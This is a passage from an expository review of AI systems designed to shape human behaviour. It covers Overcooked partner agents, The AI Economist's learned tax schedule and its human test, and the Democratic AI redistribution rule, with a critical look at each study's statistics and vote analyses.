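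The recordings contained no successful attempts to influence a partner, so the agent had to combine pieces of different games. In one game, someone puts a plate on a counter, and in another, someone picks up a nearby plate. From these, the agent could infer that leaving a plate beside a person may get them to serve the soup. The training also penalizes actions that are rare in the recordings, which helps the agent avoid the unfamiliar situations that also limit imitation models.

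Hong and colleagues gave the agent goals that a person playing the ordinary game would miss, such as earning double points for soups made only of tomatoes or for soups that the person delivers. They report that the agent steered people towards better performance on such tasks. A second version also estimated the person's current strategy, so it could, for instance, block the way to the onions only until the person switched to tomatoes. A person who didn't want to make tomato soup might not consider this help.

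## Tax schedules learned in simulation and tried on people

A tax schedule also changes what people do, but it does so openly and applies the same rates to everyone. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues, most of whom worked at the software company Salesforce, trained a social planner to set income tax in a small simulated economy. The planner trained only with self-interested simulated players, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues had started from recordings of people.

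### The economy and the planner's goal

Four simulated workers move around a grid that water divides into four quadrants. They gather wood and stone, and can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns them coins. The least skilled worker gets 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled gets 22.2. Workers can also buy and sell wood and stone in a market. Everything they do costs labour, and each worker learns to maximise

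*u* = (*x*⁰·⁷⁷ − 1) / 0.77 − *l*,

where *x* is the worker's coins and *l* is the labour spent so far. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra coin is worth a little less than the one before, so at some point another house is no longer worth the effort.

Without taxes, the two least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled one bought materials and built houses. Nobody had programmed these roles. Incomes were very unequal.

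Each game has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The researchers copied the brackets from the US federal system, converting every $1,000 to one coin. The first bracket ends at 9.7 coins, so someone who earns 20 coins pays the first rate on 9.7 of them and the second rate on the other 10.3. At the end of the period, the four workers share the tax revenue equally. The planner can see what everyone owns and earns, but not how skilled they are.

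The planner's reward is the rise in equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is

1 − Gini × *N* / (*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of workers. It is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Multiplying the two sounds like an even compromise, but for four workers the product works out to

2*x*₁ + (4/3)*x*₂ + (2/3)*x*₃ + 0 · *x*₄,

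where *x*₁ is what the poorest worker ends up with and *x*₄ is what the richest ends up with. The richest worker's final wealth counts for nothing. If everyone has 40 coins, the score is 160, and it is still 160 if one of them has 280 instead. This planner therefore has a reason to keep the richest worker productive only because that worker pays taxes and buys materials from the others.

### Training workers and planner together

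The workers have to keep learning while the planner learns. If they had stopped before the planner started, they would have carried on building even when taxed at 100%. In this two-level training, the workers adapt to the taxes and the planner adapts to how they respond.

Training is difficult because the planner and the workers each keep changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Early on, the planner sets roughly random tax rates, and workers who lose most of their income may learn not to work. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes capped at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%. They also rewarded the planner for keeping some randomness in its choices, so that it would not settle on one schedule too early.

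Data recorded under one tax schedule may not predict how people would behave under another, a problem economists call the Lucas critique. Learning the schedule in simulation avoids this problem because simulated workers can relearn their jobs under every new tax, but this helps only if people would adapt in roughly the same way.

### The Saez formula

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal tax rate at income *z* as

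*τ*(*z*) = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*).

*G* is how much weight society gives to extra money for people earning more than *z*. *α* is large when many people earn about *z* compared with the number who earn more. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which income rises when a tax change lets people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

A higher rate at *z* collects money from everyone who earns more than *z*, but it discourages only the people whose next coin falls at that point. The formula balances these two effects. For example, if *G* is 0.2 and *α* is 1.5, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a rate of 38%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 15%. The elasticity is hard to estimate in practice. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from the simulated workers' recent incomes and tax rates.

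Their other two baselines were the US federal rates of 2018 and no taxes at all.

### A 16% gain in simulation

The planner scored 16% higher on equality times productivity than the Saez formula, the next best. Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%.

The US rates rise with income and the Saez rates in this economy mostly fell, but the learned rates did neither consistently. The learned schedule had the highest top rate, on incomes above 510 coins, but a lower rate between 160 and 510, and its rates on smaller incomes were sometimes above and sometimes below those of the other schedules. After receiving their share of the revenue, the less skilled workers ended up with more than under any other schedule.

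Part of the gain came from trade. Under the learned schedule, the most skilled worker bought more materials from the others and gathered fewer than under the Saez rates. This left that worker more time for building and gave the workers who sold materials more money.

The simulated workers also found that they could pay less tax by alternating between periods of high and low income. Under a schedule with lower rates on some higher incomes, they owed less this way than they would have on a steady income. The planner still outperformed the alternatives.

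### The test on Mechanical Turk

Zheng and colleagues then recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. They first ran qualifying rounds without information about taxes, which gave them a pool of about 300 people who knew the game. Participants played in groups of four, and each session had four games, one under each tax system, in random order. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their coins and labour. Total pay averaged $11.26 for about half an hour.

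The researchers had to simplify the game:

- They removed trading, because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough.
- Only building cost labour, and it cost 50% more than before. Walking and gathering were free.
- A game lasted five minutes, so each tax period lasted 30 seconds.
- The screen told participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current period.
- The researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three, because people earned less than the simulated workers.

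They also replaced the planner with a fixed schedule from one of their training runs. This schedule, which they called "Camelback" for its shape, taxed incomes between 39 and 160 coins (before the division by three) more heavily than the other schedules did. They had picked it from several learned schedules that matched or beat the baselines in simulation.

The researchers published a different main measure for each of the study's two batches. The second, income-weighted welfare, averages participants' *u* but gives more weight to those with fewer coins. Someone with 50 coins counts twice as much as someone with 100.

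| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58 | 57 |
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Groups | Could change between games | Stayed the same for four games |
| Measure | Equality times productivity | Income-weighted welfare |
| Learned schedule against no taxes | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |
| Learned schedule against US rates | Similar | Significantly higher |
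| Learned schedule against Saez rates | Similar | Significantly higher |

The 16% lead over Saez shrank to no detectable difference on the measure the planner had trained for. The learned schedule did better on the other measure, which is closer to the goal the researchers had given the Saez formula. Since they published each measure for only one batch, it is hard to tell whether the schedule was generally better for poorer participants or the two batches happened to turn out differently. Salesforce nevertheless described the planner as "effective in simulations with human participants".

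Both results have statistical weaknesses. All four players in a game share one value of equality times productivity, but the test for the first batch treated them as separate observations. The 51 games gave only about 13 per tax system, and productivity varied widely, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 16%. The test for the second batch compared groups, which is safer. But 68 games, at four games per group, require at least 17 groups of four players, or 68 places. Only 57 people took part, so some must have played in more than one group.

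The researchers also dropped the 14 games out of 125 in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total. They wanted to remove games with bad connections or inactive players, but a tax that discourages work would also lower earnings, so this rule could have hidden some of the harm done by an unpopular tax. Excluding games based on connection records or inactivity would have avoided the problem.

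### What people did differently

Players cannot walk through each other's houses, and some participants built houses to shut others out of areas with wood or stone, or to trap them in corners. The simulated workers had not learned to do this, although their game also allowed it. Participants often ended up with lower *u* than the simulated workers, sometimes because another participant had blocked them.

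Zheng and colleagues attribute the blocking partly to the lack of trade. Simulated workers could benefit from neighbours who gathered materials because they could buy those materials. Without trade, neighbours only compete for the same wood. The researchers also suspect that people commonly expect to benefit from fencing off resources. They could have separated these explanations by training new simulated workers in the game without trade. If those workers had also started blocking, the rule change would explain much of the behaviour; if not, people more likely brought it to the game themselves.

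Either way, the planner had never trained with workers who behaved like this. An income tax is also a poor way to deal with the behaviour, because someone who walls off a quarry pays no more tax than someone who earns the same income without doing so.

In other respects, the study made participants more like the simulated workers. A counter of profitable houses did a calculation for them that the workers had learned by trial and error. Zheng and colleagues found that the counter made results less variable, which is useful for comparing taxes. But because of it, the study provides little evidence about how people respond to a tax they have to work out for themselves, as most taxpayers do.

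The exit survey covered participants' strategies, what had confused them and whether the game had lagged, but not which tax they thought was fair or would choose to live under. The later Democratic AI study used models of human players to train its rule, with the goal that people would choose it.

### Did the simulated gain fail to carry over?

The experiment with people did not really test the 16% gain, because that gain came from a planner that could change its rates every period, whereas participants played under a fixed schedule. In simulation, too, Zheng and colleagues describe that fixed schedule only as competitive with Saez, so they should have expected roughly the tie with Saez that they found among people.

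Removing trade probably helped the Saez formula as well, because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't change anyone else's income, and trade breaks this assumption. In the journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the two least skilled workers earned less when the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins. They never earned enough to pay that rate, but the most skilled worker was buying fewer materials from them. In a simpler economy without such interactions, where 100 workers each made a single decision about how much to work, the learned planner and the Saez formula produced nearly the same taxes.

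The 2022 article also compared the planner with a better-tuned formula. An ordinary regression on the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, so the researchers used the best value they could find for each economy. The planner then beat the formula on equality times productivity by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. Some of the original 16% lead may have come from a poor estimate of the elasticity, although the researchers also changed the training between the two versions.

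### Later work stayed in simulation

Neither the 2022 article nor the 2021 preprint, *The AI Economist*, includes the human study. The article argues that it is reasonable to assume workers are rational about taxes, because the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. A participant with 30 seconds per tax period and a few dollars at stake hardly meets those conditions, so the researchers had some reason not to treat the experiment as decisive. Without it, however, the article has no evidence from people. It says that its conclusions are not meant for real-world use, and that simulations would first need real data and more realistic models of behaviour.

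Tacchetti and colleagues, including David Parkes from the original team, doubt that voters would accept the learned taxes. They describe marginal rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. The rates are less harsh on the poor than they sound, because everyone gets an equal share of the revenue and the less skilled workers received more than they paid. An experiment could test whether people would see it that way, but the Mechanical Turk survey did not. Tacchetti and colleagues also describe a later project that used the same approach to study Covid-19 lockdowns, again with a simulated economy.

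More recent versions replace the small neural networks with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each worker is a language model with an invented biography. It decides how much to work based on its income and on a language model's judgment of how satisfied a person with that biography would be. Another language model, the planner, proposes new tax rates after the workers have had a "tax year" to adjust. *TaxAgent* (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes and reports greater equality without much loss of productivity in its simulated economy.

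These workers can have opinions about taxes, unlike the simulated workers of 2020. *LLM Economist* describes, for example, entrepreneurs who dislike redistribution and public servants who are content with moderate rates. But these opinions come from the workers' biographies and what the language model has learned about such people, not from anyone who has paid the tax. *Position* (2026), which discusses this kind of simulation as a way to forecast AI's effects on jobs, warns that the simulated behaviour may reflect the model's biases instead of the population. It recommends using such simulations alongside existing methods, mainly to generate and test hypotheses. An experiment with paid participants could test whether entrepreneurs and public servants react to a new tax as their simulated counterparts do.

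## How the Democratic AI redistribution rule was trained

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a mechanism designer to win votes, whereas the planner in *The AI Economist* was trained towards a goal its researchers had chosen. The mechanism designer divided a common fund among four players, and its reward was the number of votes that simulated players would give its rule over a rival one.

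### The investment game

The game is a public goods game for four players. In each round, one player, chosen at random at the start, receives 10 coins, and the other three all receive the same number, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. These endowments stay the same for the whole session. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into the fund and keeps the rest. The software multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a mechanism, which participants knew as a "referee", pays all of it back to the players. A player who starts the round with *e* coins, contributes *c* and is paid *y* ends it with *e* − *c* + *y*.

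Participants first played ten rounds with the fund split equally. They then played ten rounds under each of two referees, voted for one of them, and played four more rounds. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8. Nobody told participants what rule a referee followed, so they had to infer it. After each round they saw what everyone had contributed, what an equal split would have paid, and what the referee paid instead.

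### Three rules for sharing the fund

Koster and colleagues started with three rules that people had already devised, each associated with a view of fairness:

- The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same amount, whatever they contributed. This is the standard public goods game.
- The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution, so nobody gains or loses from what the others do.
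- The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that they contributed. The idea is that people are responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

If the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, and the richer player contributes 5 coins while the others contribute all 4 of theirs, the fund is 17 × 1.6 = 27.2 coins. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so the richer player receives 0.5/3.5 of the fund and each of the others receives 1/3.5.

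| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three belong to a family of rules with two adjustable numbers, *v* and *w*, which the researchers call the "ideological manifold". The payout to player *i* is

*y*ᵢ = *v* · *y*ᵢ(rel) + (1 − *v*) · *y*ᵢ(abs),

where

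*y*ᵢ(abs) = 1.6 · (*w* · *c*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) · *c*₋ᵢ) and

*y*ᵢ(rel) = 1.6 · (*C*/*P*) · (*w* · *ρ*ᵢ + (1 − *w*) · *ρ*₋ᵢ).

Here *c*ᵢ is the player's contribution and *ρ*ᵢ is that contribution as a fraction of the player's endowment. *c*₋ᵢ and *ρ*₋ᵢ are the averages of these quantities for the other three players, and *C* and *P* are the totals for all four. The factor *C*/*P* makes the payouts add up to the fund.

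The number *w* sets how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than other people's, and *v* sets how much contributions count as fractions rather than coins. The libertarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and the liberal egalitarian rule has *w* = 1 and *v* = 1. At *w* = ¼, everyone's contribution counts equally towards everyone's payout, so the rule is strict egalitarian for any *v*. A rule halfway between the libertarian and liberal egalitarian ones would pay about 5.9 coins to the richer player in the example and 7.1 to each of the others.

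### How contributions moved under each rule

In the first experiment, 756 people played under these rules, in groups where the three other players had 2, 4 or 10 coins. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule, as they usually do in public goods games, and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute more, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which limited the fund for everyone.

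The richer player also contributed less under the liberal egalitarian rule when the others had less (p < 0.001). This effect was absent under the strict egalitarian rule (p = 0.745) and not quite significant under the libertarian rule (p = 0.069).

The table shows why the liberal egalitarian rule discourages the richer player. It gives the number of coins she has at the end of a round, including those she kept, when the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4 and the other players contribute everything.

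| Rule | She contributes 0 | She contributes 5 | She contributes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 14.8 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Libertarian | 10.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player does best by keeping all her coins. If everyone contributes in full, each player receives a quarter of the fund, so the richer player, who starts with 10 coins, gains only if the others start with more than 5 each. If they start with fewer, she subsidises them at a loss. Surprisingly, richer players kept contributing.

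The order of play could explain some of these patterns. The strict egalitarian results came from the opening ten rounds, before participants had met any referee, and the researchers did not balance the order of the other two rules. They report almost the same pattern in their second experiment, where they did balance the order of the referees.

To win votes, a designer therefore has to stop free riders from emptying the fund and keep the poorer players from falling far behind. If it takes too much from the richest player to do this, that player stops contributing and there is less to share.

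### Simulated players and simulated voters

Koster and colleagues trained models to imitate human players, using pilot sessions in which about 4,000 people played 4,809 ten-round games under various mechanisms. Each model is a recurrent network. Before each round, it receives the four players' endowments, their latest contributions (in coins and as fractions of their endowments) and their latest payouts. It then gives a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins, ruling out any the player cannot afford. Four copies of the model make up a simulated group.

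The pilot games did not match the final experiments closely. According to the supplement to the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), only 648 of them had one player with 10 coins and three with 2 or 4. None had three players with 6 or 8, although the final experiments included both. In many games, a program played random moves in place of someone who had dropped out, and the researchers left those moves out of the training. They also tested the models on 384 new people who played in conditions much closer to the final ones, and chose the network's size and other settings by how well it predicted these players' contributions.

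The researchers did not train a network to vote. They wrote a formula, based on their finding in the pilots that people's votes depended most on payout relative to endowment. If *R* is the sum over ten rounds of a player's payout divided by her endowment, the probability that she votes for rule A over rule B is

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

If *R* is the same under both rules, the probability is 50%. The slope of 1.4 sets how sharply it rises as one rule pays more than the other. Koster and colleagues report that training produced similar rules across a wide range of slopes.

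They then used the simulated players to choose a rival for the designer. They sampled rules from the two-number family and had the simulated players vote on every pair. The liberal egalitarian rule won, although some margins were narrow, such as its 53.3% of the simulated votes against the libertarian rule. The same formula produced these votes, so any bias in it would also have affected the choice of rival.

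### Training the designer

The mechanism designer is a graph network, a type of neural network that treats the players as connected points and applies the same calculation to each of them. Its inputs are each player's endowment, contribution and fraction of the endowment contributed in the current round. It outputs four positive weights that add up to 1, which set each player's share of the fund. If two players swap seats, each still receives the same payout, so payouts do not depend on player number.

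The researchers also gave the network no memory, so it cannot reduce a player's payout because of what she did in earlier rounds. This probably rules out some useful strategies. But the same contributions always produce the same payouts, so the researchers could draw the whole rule as a map of payouts.

Training took 10,000 updates. For each one, the computer simulated 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, paired them up, and calculated the probability that each of the 2,048 simulated players would vote for the designer. In total, it simulated about 5 million games under the designer's rule, roughly a thousand times the number that people had played in the pilots. The three poorer players had between 2 and 10 coins, a wider range than in the final experiments, so that the network would not just memorize a few cases.

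A payout affects votes in two ways, and the training method, a form of policy gradient, accounts for both. It adjusts the network in the direction

∇*V* + *V* · Σ ∇ log *p*(*c*ᵢₜ),

where *V* is the expected number of votes, *c*ᵢₜ is what simulated player *i* contributed in round *t*, *p*(*c*ᵢₜ) is the probability that the imitation model gave to that contribution, and ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the network. The first term is the direct effect. With contributions held fixed, paying a player more makes her more likely to vote for the rule.

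The second term accounts for how payouts may change what players contribute in later rounds. Contributions come in whole coins, so the computer cannot calculate their effect by changing them very slightly. Instead, the term trains the network to favour payouts that raise the probability of the contributions seen in games with many votes. The researchers subtract the average from *V*, so contributions seen in games with few votes become less likely. The sum starts at the second round because nobody has received a payout before the first.

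The researchers repeated the whole procedure to keep the imitation models accurate as the payouts changed. They tested early versions of the rule on people and added the results to the training data.

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much of the same team, measured how quickly such models go out of date. It ran seven cycles of recording people, fitting models and retraining the designer. On the fourth set of recordings, a model fitted to the first two sets had a prediction error 23.3% higher than a model fitted to all four. Including the third set reduced the gap to 13.8%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the model fitted to all four sets was predicting games it had been fitted to.

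### The rule it found

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the designer's rule bases payouts on the fraction of their endowment that players contribute, so a player who gives 4 coins out of 4 receives more than one who gives 5 out of 10. But the designer's rule pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment, whereas the liberal egalitarian rule pays them something for every coin.

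No rule in the two-number family has such a threshold, because under all of them each extra coin or fraction counts as much as the last. The designer had to beat the best of these rules, so it makes sense that its main departure was a feature none of them could have. Koster and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of ideas from across the political spectrum, with help for those who start with less and strictness towards free riders.

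However, the threshold cannot apply to everyone at once. The network's weights always add up to 1, so whatever it withholds from one player goes to the others. If four players with 10 coins each contribute 3, the network receives identical information about all of them and must pay each a quarter of the fund, or 4.8 coins. Low contributors lose out only when someone else has contributed more. According to the preprint, the rule therefore gives players a strong incentive to compete in contributing.

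Equal endowments isolate the effect of the threshold. When everyone has 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, because contributions rank the same whether they are measured in coins or as fractions of the endowment. Tacchetti and colleagues report that the learned rule still differed from them, paying generous contributors more than 1.6 times what they put in. They suggest that this helped participants, who had to discover the rule by playing, learn more quickly that contributing pays. The extra money comes from people who contributed less, so there is none once everyone contributes in full.

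### Did the voting formula make the rule favour poorer players?

The voting formula divides payouts by endowments, so one coin counts five times as much for a player with 2 coins as for a player with 10. Suppose each player is undecided between two rules, and one rule then pays that player one extra coin over the whole game. The probability of voting for that rule rises from 50% to 67% for the poorer player and to 53.5% for the richer one. Training a designer to win votes from such players therefore rewards it for giving coins to the poor. If people don't vote this way, the researchers may have built in the rule's progressive character themselves.

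Dividing a player's payout by her endowment has a limited effect on the vote. Her endowment is the same under both rules, so the division never changes which rule pays her more, only how reliably a small difference wins her vote. When the differences are large, the number of poorer players matters much more.

If the endowments are again 10, 4, 4 and 4 and everyone contributes in full, the libertarian rule pays the richer player 16 coins a round and the others 6.4, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 8.8. Over ten rounds, each poorer player gets 24 coins more under the liberal egalitarian rule, so according to the formula she almost certainly votes for it. If the formula divided everyone's payout by 10 instead, she would still vote for it with a probability of about 97%. The richer player would vote against it either way. Because three of the four voters are poorer, a designer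 seeking votes would favour the poorer players even if every coin counted the same.

The poorer players' votes also depend on the richer player's coins. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the richer player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, each poorer player receives 6.4 coins if everyone contributes, but only 3.2 if the richer player contributes nothing. When Koster and colleagues replaced the imitation models with self-interested simulated players who voted by the same formula, training produced a rule that largely neglected the richer player. How progressive the rule is therefore depends on both the voting formula and how the simulated players respond when a rule pays them badly.

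The formula matters most when two rules pay similar amounts, which could easily have happened in training because the rival rule was already generous to the poor. Whether the formula pushed the learned rule too far depends on how people actually vote.

The supplement has some evidence on this. After the final experiments, the researchers predicted participants' votes from their payouts under the two rules, measured both relative to endowment and in coins, and from the group's total contributions. For each kind of payout, the table gives the *t* statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

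| Rival to the learned rule | Payout relative to endowment | Payout in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.70 | 1.93 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 |
| Rule trained with self-interested players | 3.41 | 1.29 |

Relative payout was the only predictor that was significant in all four comparisons. The supplement calls it the strongest in all four, but payout in coins had the larger *t* statistic against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The liberal egalitarian result is a particular problem for the formula, because that rule was the rival used in training.

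A more realistic formula would probably count both kinds of payout. Suppose the two mattered equally to someone with 4 coins. An extra coin would then move the vote of a player with 2 coins about twice as far as that of a player with 10, rather than five times as far. The true ratio is hard to estimate from these data because the two kinds of payout rise and fall together for any one person. The analysis can separate them only by comparing richer players with poorer ones, who may vote differently for other reasons.

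The formula also leaves out the coins players keep. A player who contributes all 10 of her coins and receives 8.8 ends up with fewer coins than if she had contributed nothing, but by the formula she is much better off, because her payout has risen from 0 to 8.8. This rewards the designer for drawing in contributions even when contributors would have been better off keeping their coins, and it may have encouraged the threshold.

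*HCMD-zero* partly tests both problems, because Balaguer and colleagues did not assume a voting formula. In each cycle, groups played twice under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred, so the games differed only in how people happened to play. The researchers fitted a voting model to these choices, using 1,656 participants in total, and trained the next version of the designer to win votes against a copy of itself. The first cycle used a random rule, and training included no human-made rival.

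The fitted model predicts votes from a weighted sum of all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts in each round, so it cannot divide one quantity by another. If payouts were measured in coins, as the description suggests, an extra coin in a given round would shift the odds of a vote by the same factor for rich and poor players. The model could also learn to treat a player's own contributions as a cost, which the earlier formula could not do.

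Training nevertheless arrived at a similar rule. It favours the poorer players in the same way and also pays almost nothing for contributions below a threshold. The threshold became stricter over the cycles. In groups where the poorer players had 8 coins and contributed only 2, a richer player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund under the fourth version of the rule and 6.1% under the seventh. In a final test with people, the seventh version won 54.3% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of conventional statistical significance.

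Dividing payouts by endowments was therefore probably not necessary to produce a progressive rule with a threshold, though it may have affected how much the original rule gave to poorer players. Balaguer and colleagues judged the two rules similar from maps of their payouts and did not measure the difference. They had also changed the rival and the training data as well as the voting model. A better-controlled test would keep the original imitation models and rival, retrain the designer with votes based on the coins each player ends up with, and compare what the two rules pay for the same contributions.

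## How people voted on the Democratic AI rule and what the votes mean

In the final experiments, Koster and colleagues told participants only that a referee called "A" would share out the fund for ten rounds and that a referee called "B" would then take over. One referee followed the learned rule and the other a rival rule, in either order. Participants knew from the end of the practice rounds that they would have to vote for one of the referees.

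### A vote with money attached

The vote set the odds of which referee the group would have for the last four rounds, which also counted towards players' pay. If three players chose A and one chose B, the group had a 75% chance of getting A. Each vote moved the odds by 25 percentage points whatever the other players did, so it always made sense for players to vote for the referee they wanted. Unlike in an ordinary majority vote, even someone who expected to be in the minority had good reason to choose carefully. The votes are therefore revealed preferences, although only four of the session's 34 rounds depended on them.

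The researchers then pooled the votes from all the groups. When they say that people preferred a rule by majority, they mean that it got more than half of these votes, though it may not have won in most groups.

### Votes against the three human-made rules

The learned rule won 513 of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule (66%), 450 of 740 against the libertarian rule (61%) and 951 of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule (54.5%). Koster and colleagues report 2,508 participants in this experiment, but that figure seems to leave out the 776 people in the strict egalitarian comparison, because their total of 4,776 for the first three experiments only adds up if those people are included.

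The article also has a figure that splits the votes between richer and poorer players, but its counts don't quite match the text. For example, it has 716 votes in the libertarian comparison instead of 740, and the ranges it implies across endowments are slightly different. The percentages in the table, and the other splits by player or endowment below, use the figure's counts.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule, equal endowments | Votes from poorer players, unequal endowments | Votes from richer players, unequal endowments |
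|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 70.7% | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| Libertarian | 61.7% | 76.9% | 21.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 64.5% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

The win over the strict egalitarian rule is the least surprising. Everyone had already played ten practice rounds with an equal split, under which contributions usually fall. The screen also compared the referee's payouts with an equal split, so a strict egalitarian referee appeared to do nothing. To check whether starting with an equal split had affected the votes, the researchers ran extra sessions in which a libertarian block followed the practice rounds. They say participants still preferred the learned rule in the conditions they checked, but give no figures.

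When people chose between the Democratic AI rule and the libertarian rule, they mostly voted for the one that paid them better. Nearly four in five of the richer players preferred the libertarian rule, which lets them keep the full return on their contributions.

After voting, participants answered seven questions comparing the referees. According to the supplement to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, by far the best predictor of a participant's vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off. Their answers about fairness, collaboration and the good of the group also predicted votes. The researchers conclude that people voted mostly, but not entirely, out of self-interest. Some participants may have chosen answers that justified the vote they had just cast.

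The analysis that predicted votes from payouts and contributions provides better evidence for other motives. People favoured the learned rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules more than payouts and contributions could explain (*t* = 5.57 and 3.21). The simulated voters could not have shown this, because their formula gives two rules an equal chance whenever both pay a player the same.

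### The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule

The liberal egalitarian rule had won the tournament among simulated players, so Koster and colleagues expected it to be the hardest to beat and decided in advance to recruit more people for this comparison. The next table shows how the learned rule's share of the vote changed with the poorer players' endowment. The last column gives the share the researchers had predicted using simulated players.

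| Endowment of the three poorer players | Poorer players | Richer player | All four players | Predicted by simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 40.9% | 61.4% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| 4 coins | 49.0% | 60.2% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 coins | 56.5% | 63.4% | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 coins | 55.6% | 40.0% | 51.7% | 51.5% |
| 10 coins (all equal) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Much of the overall lead comes from groups where everyone had the same endowment. In the unequal groups, the learned rule won 711 of 1,372 votes, or 51.8%. The standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points if all votes were independent, so a lead this small could easily be due to chance. This weakens the case for the rule, because its main attraction was supposed to be how it handled inequality.

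The researchers split the unequal groups by how many coins the poorer players had. They report a small but significant win for the learned rule where those players had 6 or 8 coins (54.5%, p < 0.006) and no reliable difference where they had 2 or 4 (47.4%, or 48.8% by the figure's counts). The p-value for the second result, 0.897, comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a win for the learned rule but not a loss. The preprint gives p = 0.19 for the same votes, apparently from a two-tailed test, and that is still far from significant evidence of a loss.

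With the greatest inequality, only 108 of 264 poorer players voted for the learned rule, while most richer players did. The libertarian comparison showed the reverse pattern. Comparing richer and poorer players is only one of many ways to split the data, and players in the same group judged the same games, so the result needs a second test before anyone builds on it. Koster and colleagues have published their data and an analysis notebook, which makes such checks easier. The closest thing to a replication is the follow-up by Balaguer and colleagues, in which new participants favoured a retrained rule over a baseline already known to be strong in this game.

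The votes in groups with equal endowments are the clearest evidence of what people liked. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical in these groups, so the researchers in effect ran the same comparison twice. The learned rule won 61.7% of votes in one and 64.5% in the other. It differs from its rival mainly in being harder on low contributors, which supports the researchers' view that people like a rule that penalises free riders. The votes in unequal groups are harder to interpret because the rules there also differ in how they treat rich and poor.

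The simulated players correctly predicted that the learned rule would beat all three rivals, and which rival would be hardest to beat. But they predicted that it would win about 51–52% of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality, whereas its actual share among people ranged from 46% to 64.5%. They also underestimated its overall lead over each rival. In the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, imitation models somewhat overestimated how effective the agents were.

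### A rule trained with self-interested players

The Overcooked and tax studies had suggested that an agent might not need human data to work well with people. Koster and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing their imitation models with self-interested simulated players and training a second rule. In this version, a player with an endowment of *e* coins contributes

*c* = *e* / (1 + exp(−*g*)),

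where *g* is the player's current generosity. At *g* = 0 the player contributes half. After each round, *g* moves in whichever direction would have increased the player's own earnings in that round if the others had contributed the same amounts. Players differ in how generous they are at the start and how fast they learn.

The rest of the training, including the voting formula, stayed the same, so both rules relied on some human data. The experiment measures only what the designer gained from realistic contributions.

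Of 736 new participants, 421 voted for the original rule and 315 for the one trained with self-interested players. When endowments were unequal, the second rule paid out mainly to the poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the group's surplus (total earnings divided by total endowments) was significantly lower than under the original rule (p < 0.001). When endowments were equal, the vote was nearly even, with 71 for the original rule and 77 for the second.

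The researchers say that neglecting the richer player hurt everyone, including the poorer players. The poorer players' votes support this only in part. When they had 6 or 8 coins, 63% of them preferred the original rule, but when they had 2 or 4 coins, they were almost evenly split (106 of 219 for the original). In the latter case, the original rule led slightly only because 50 of the 73 richer players chose it.

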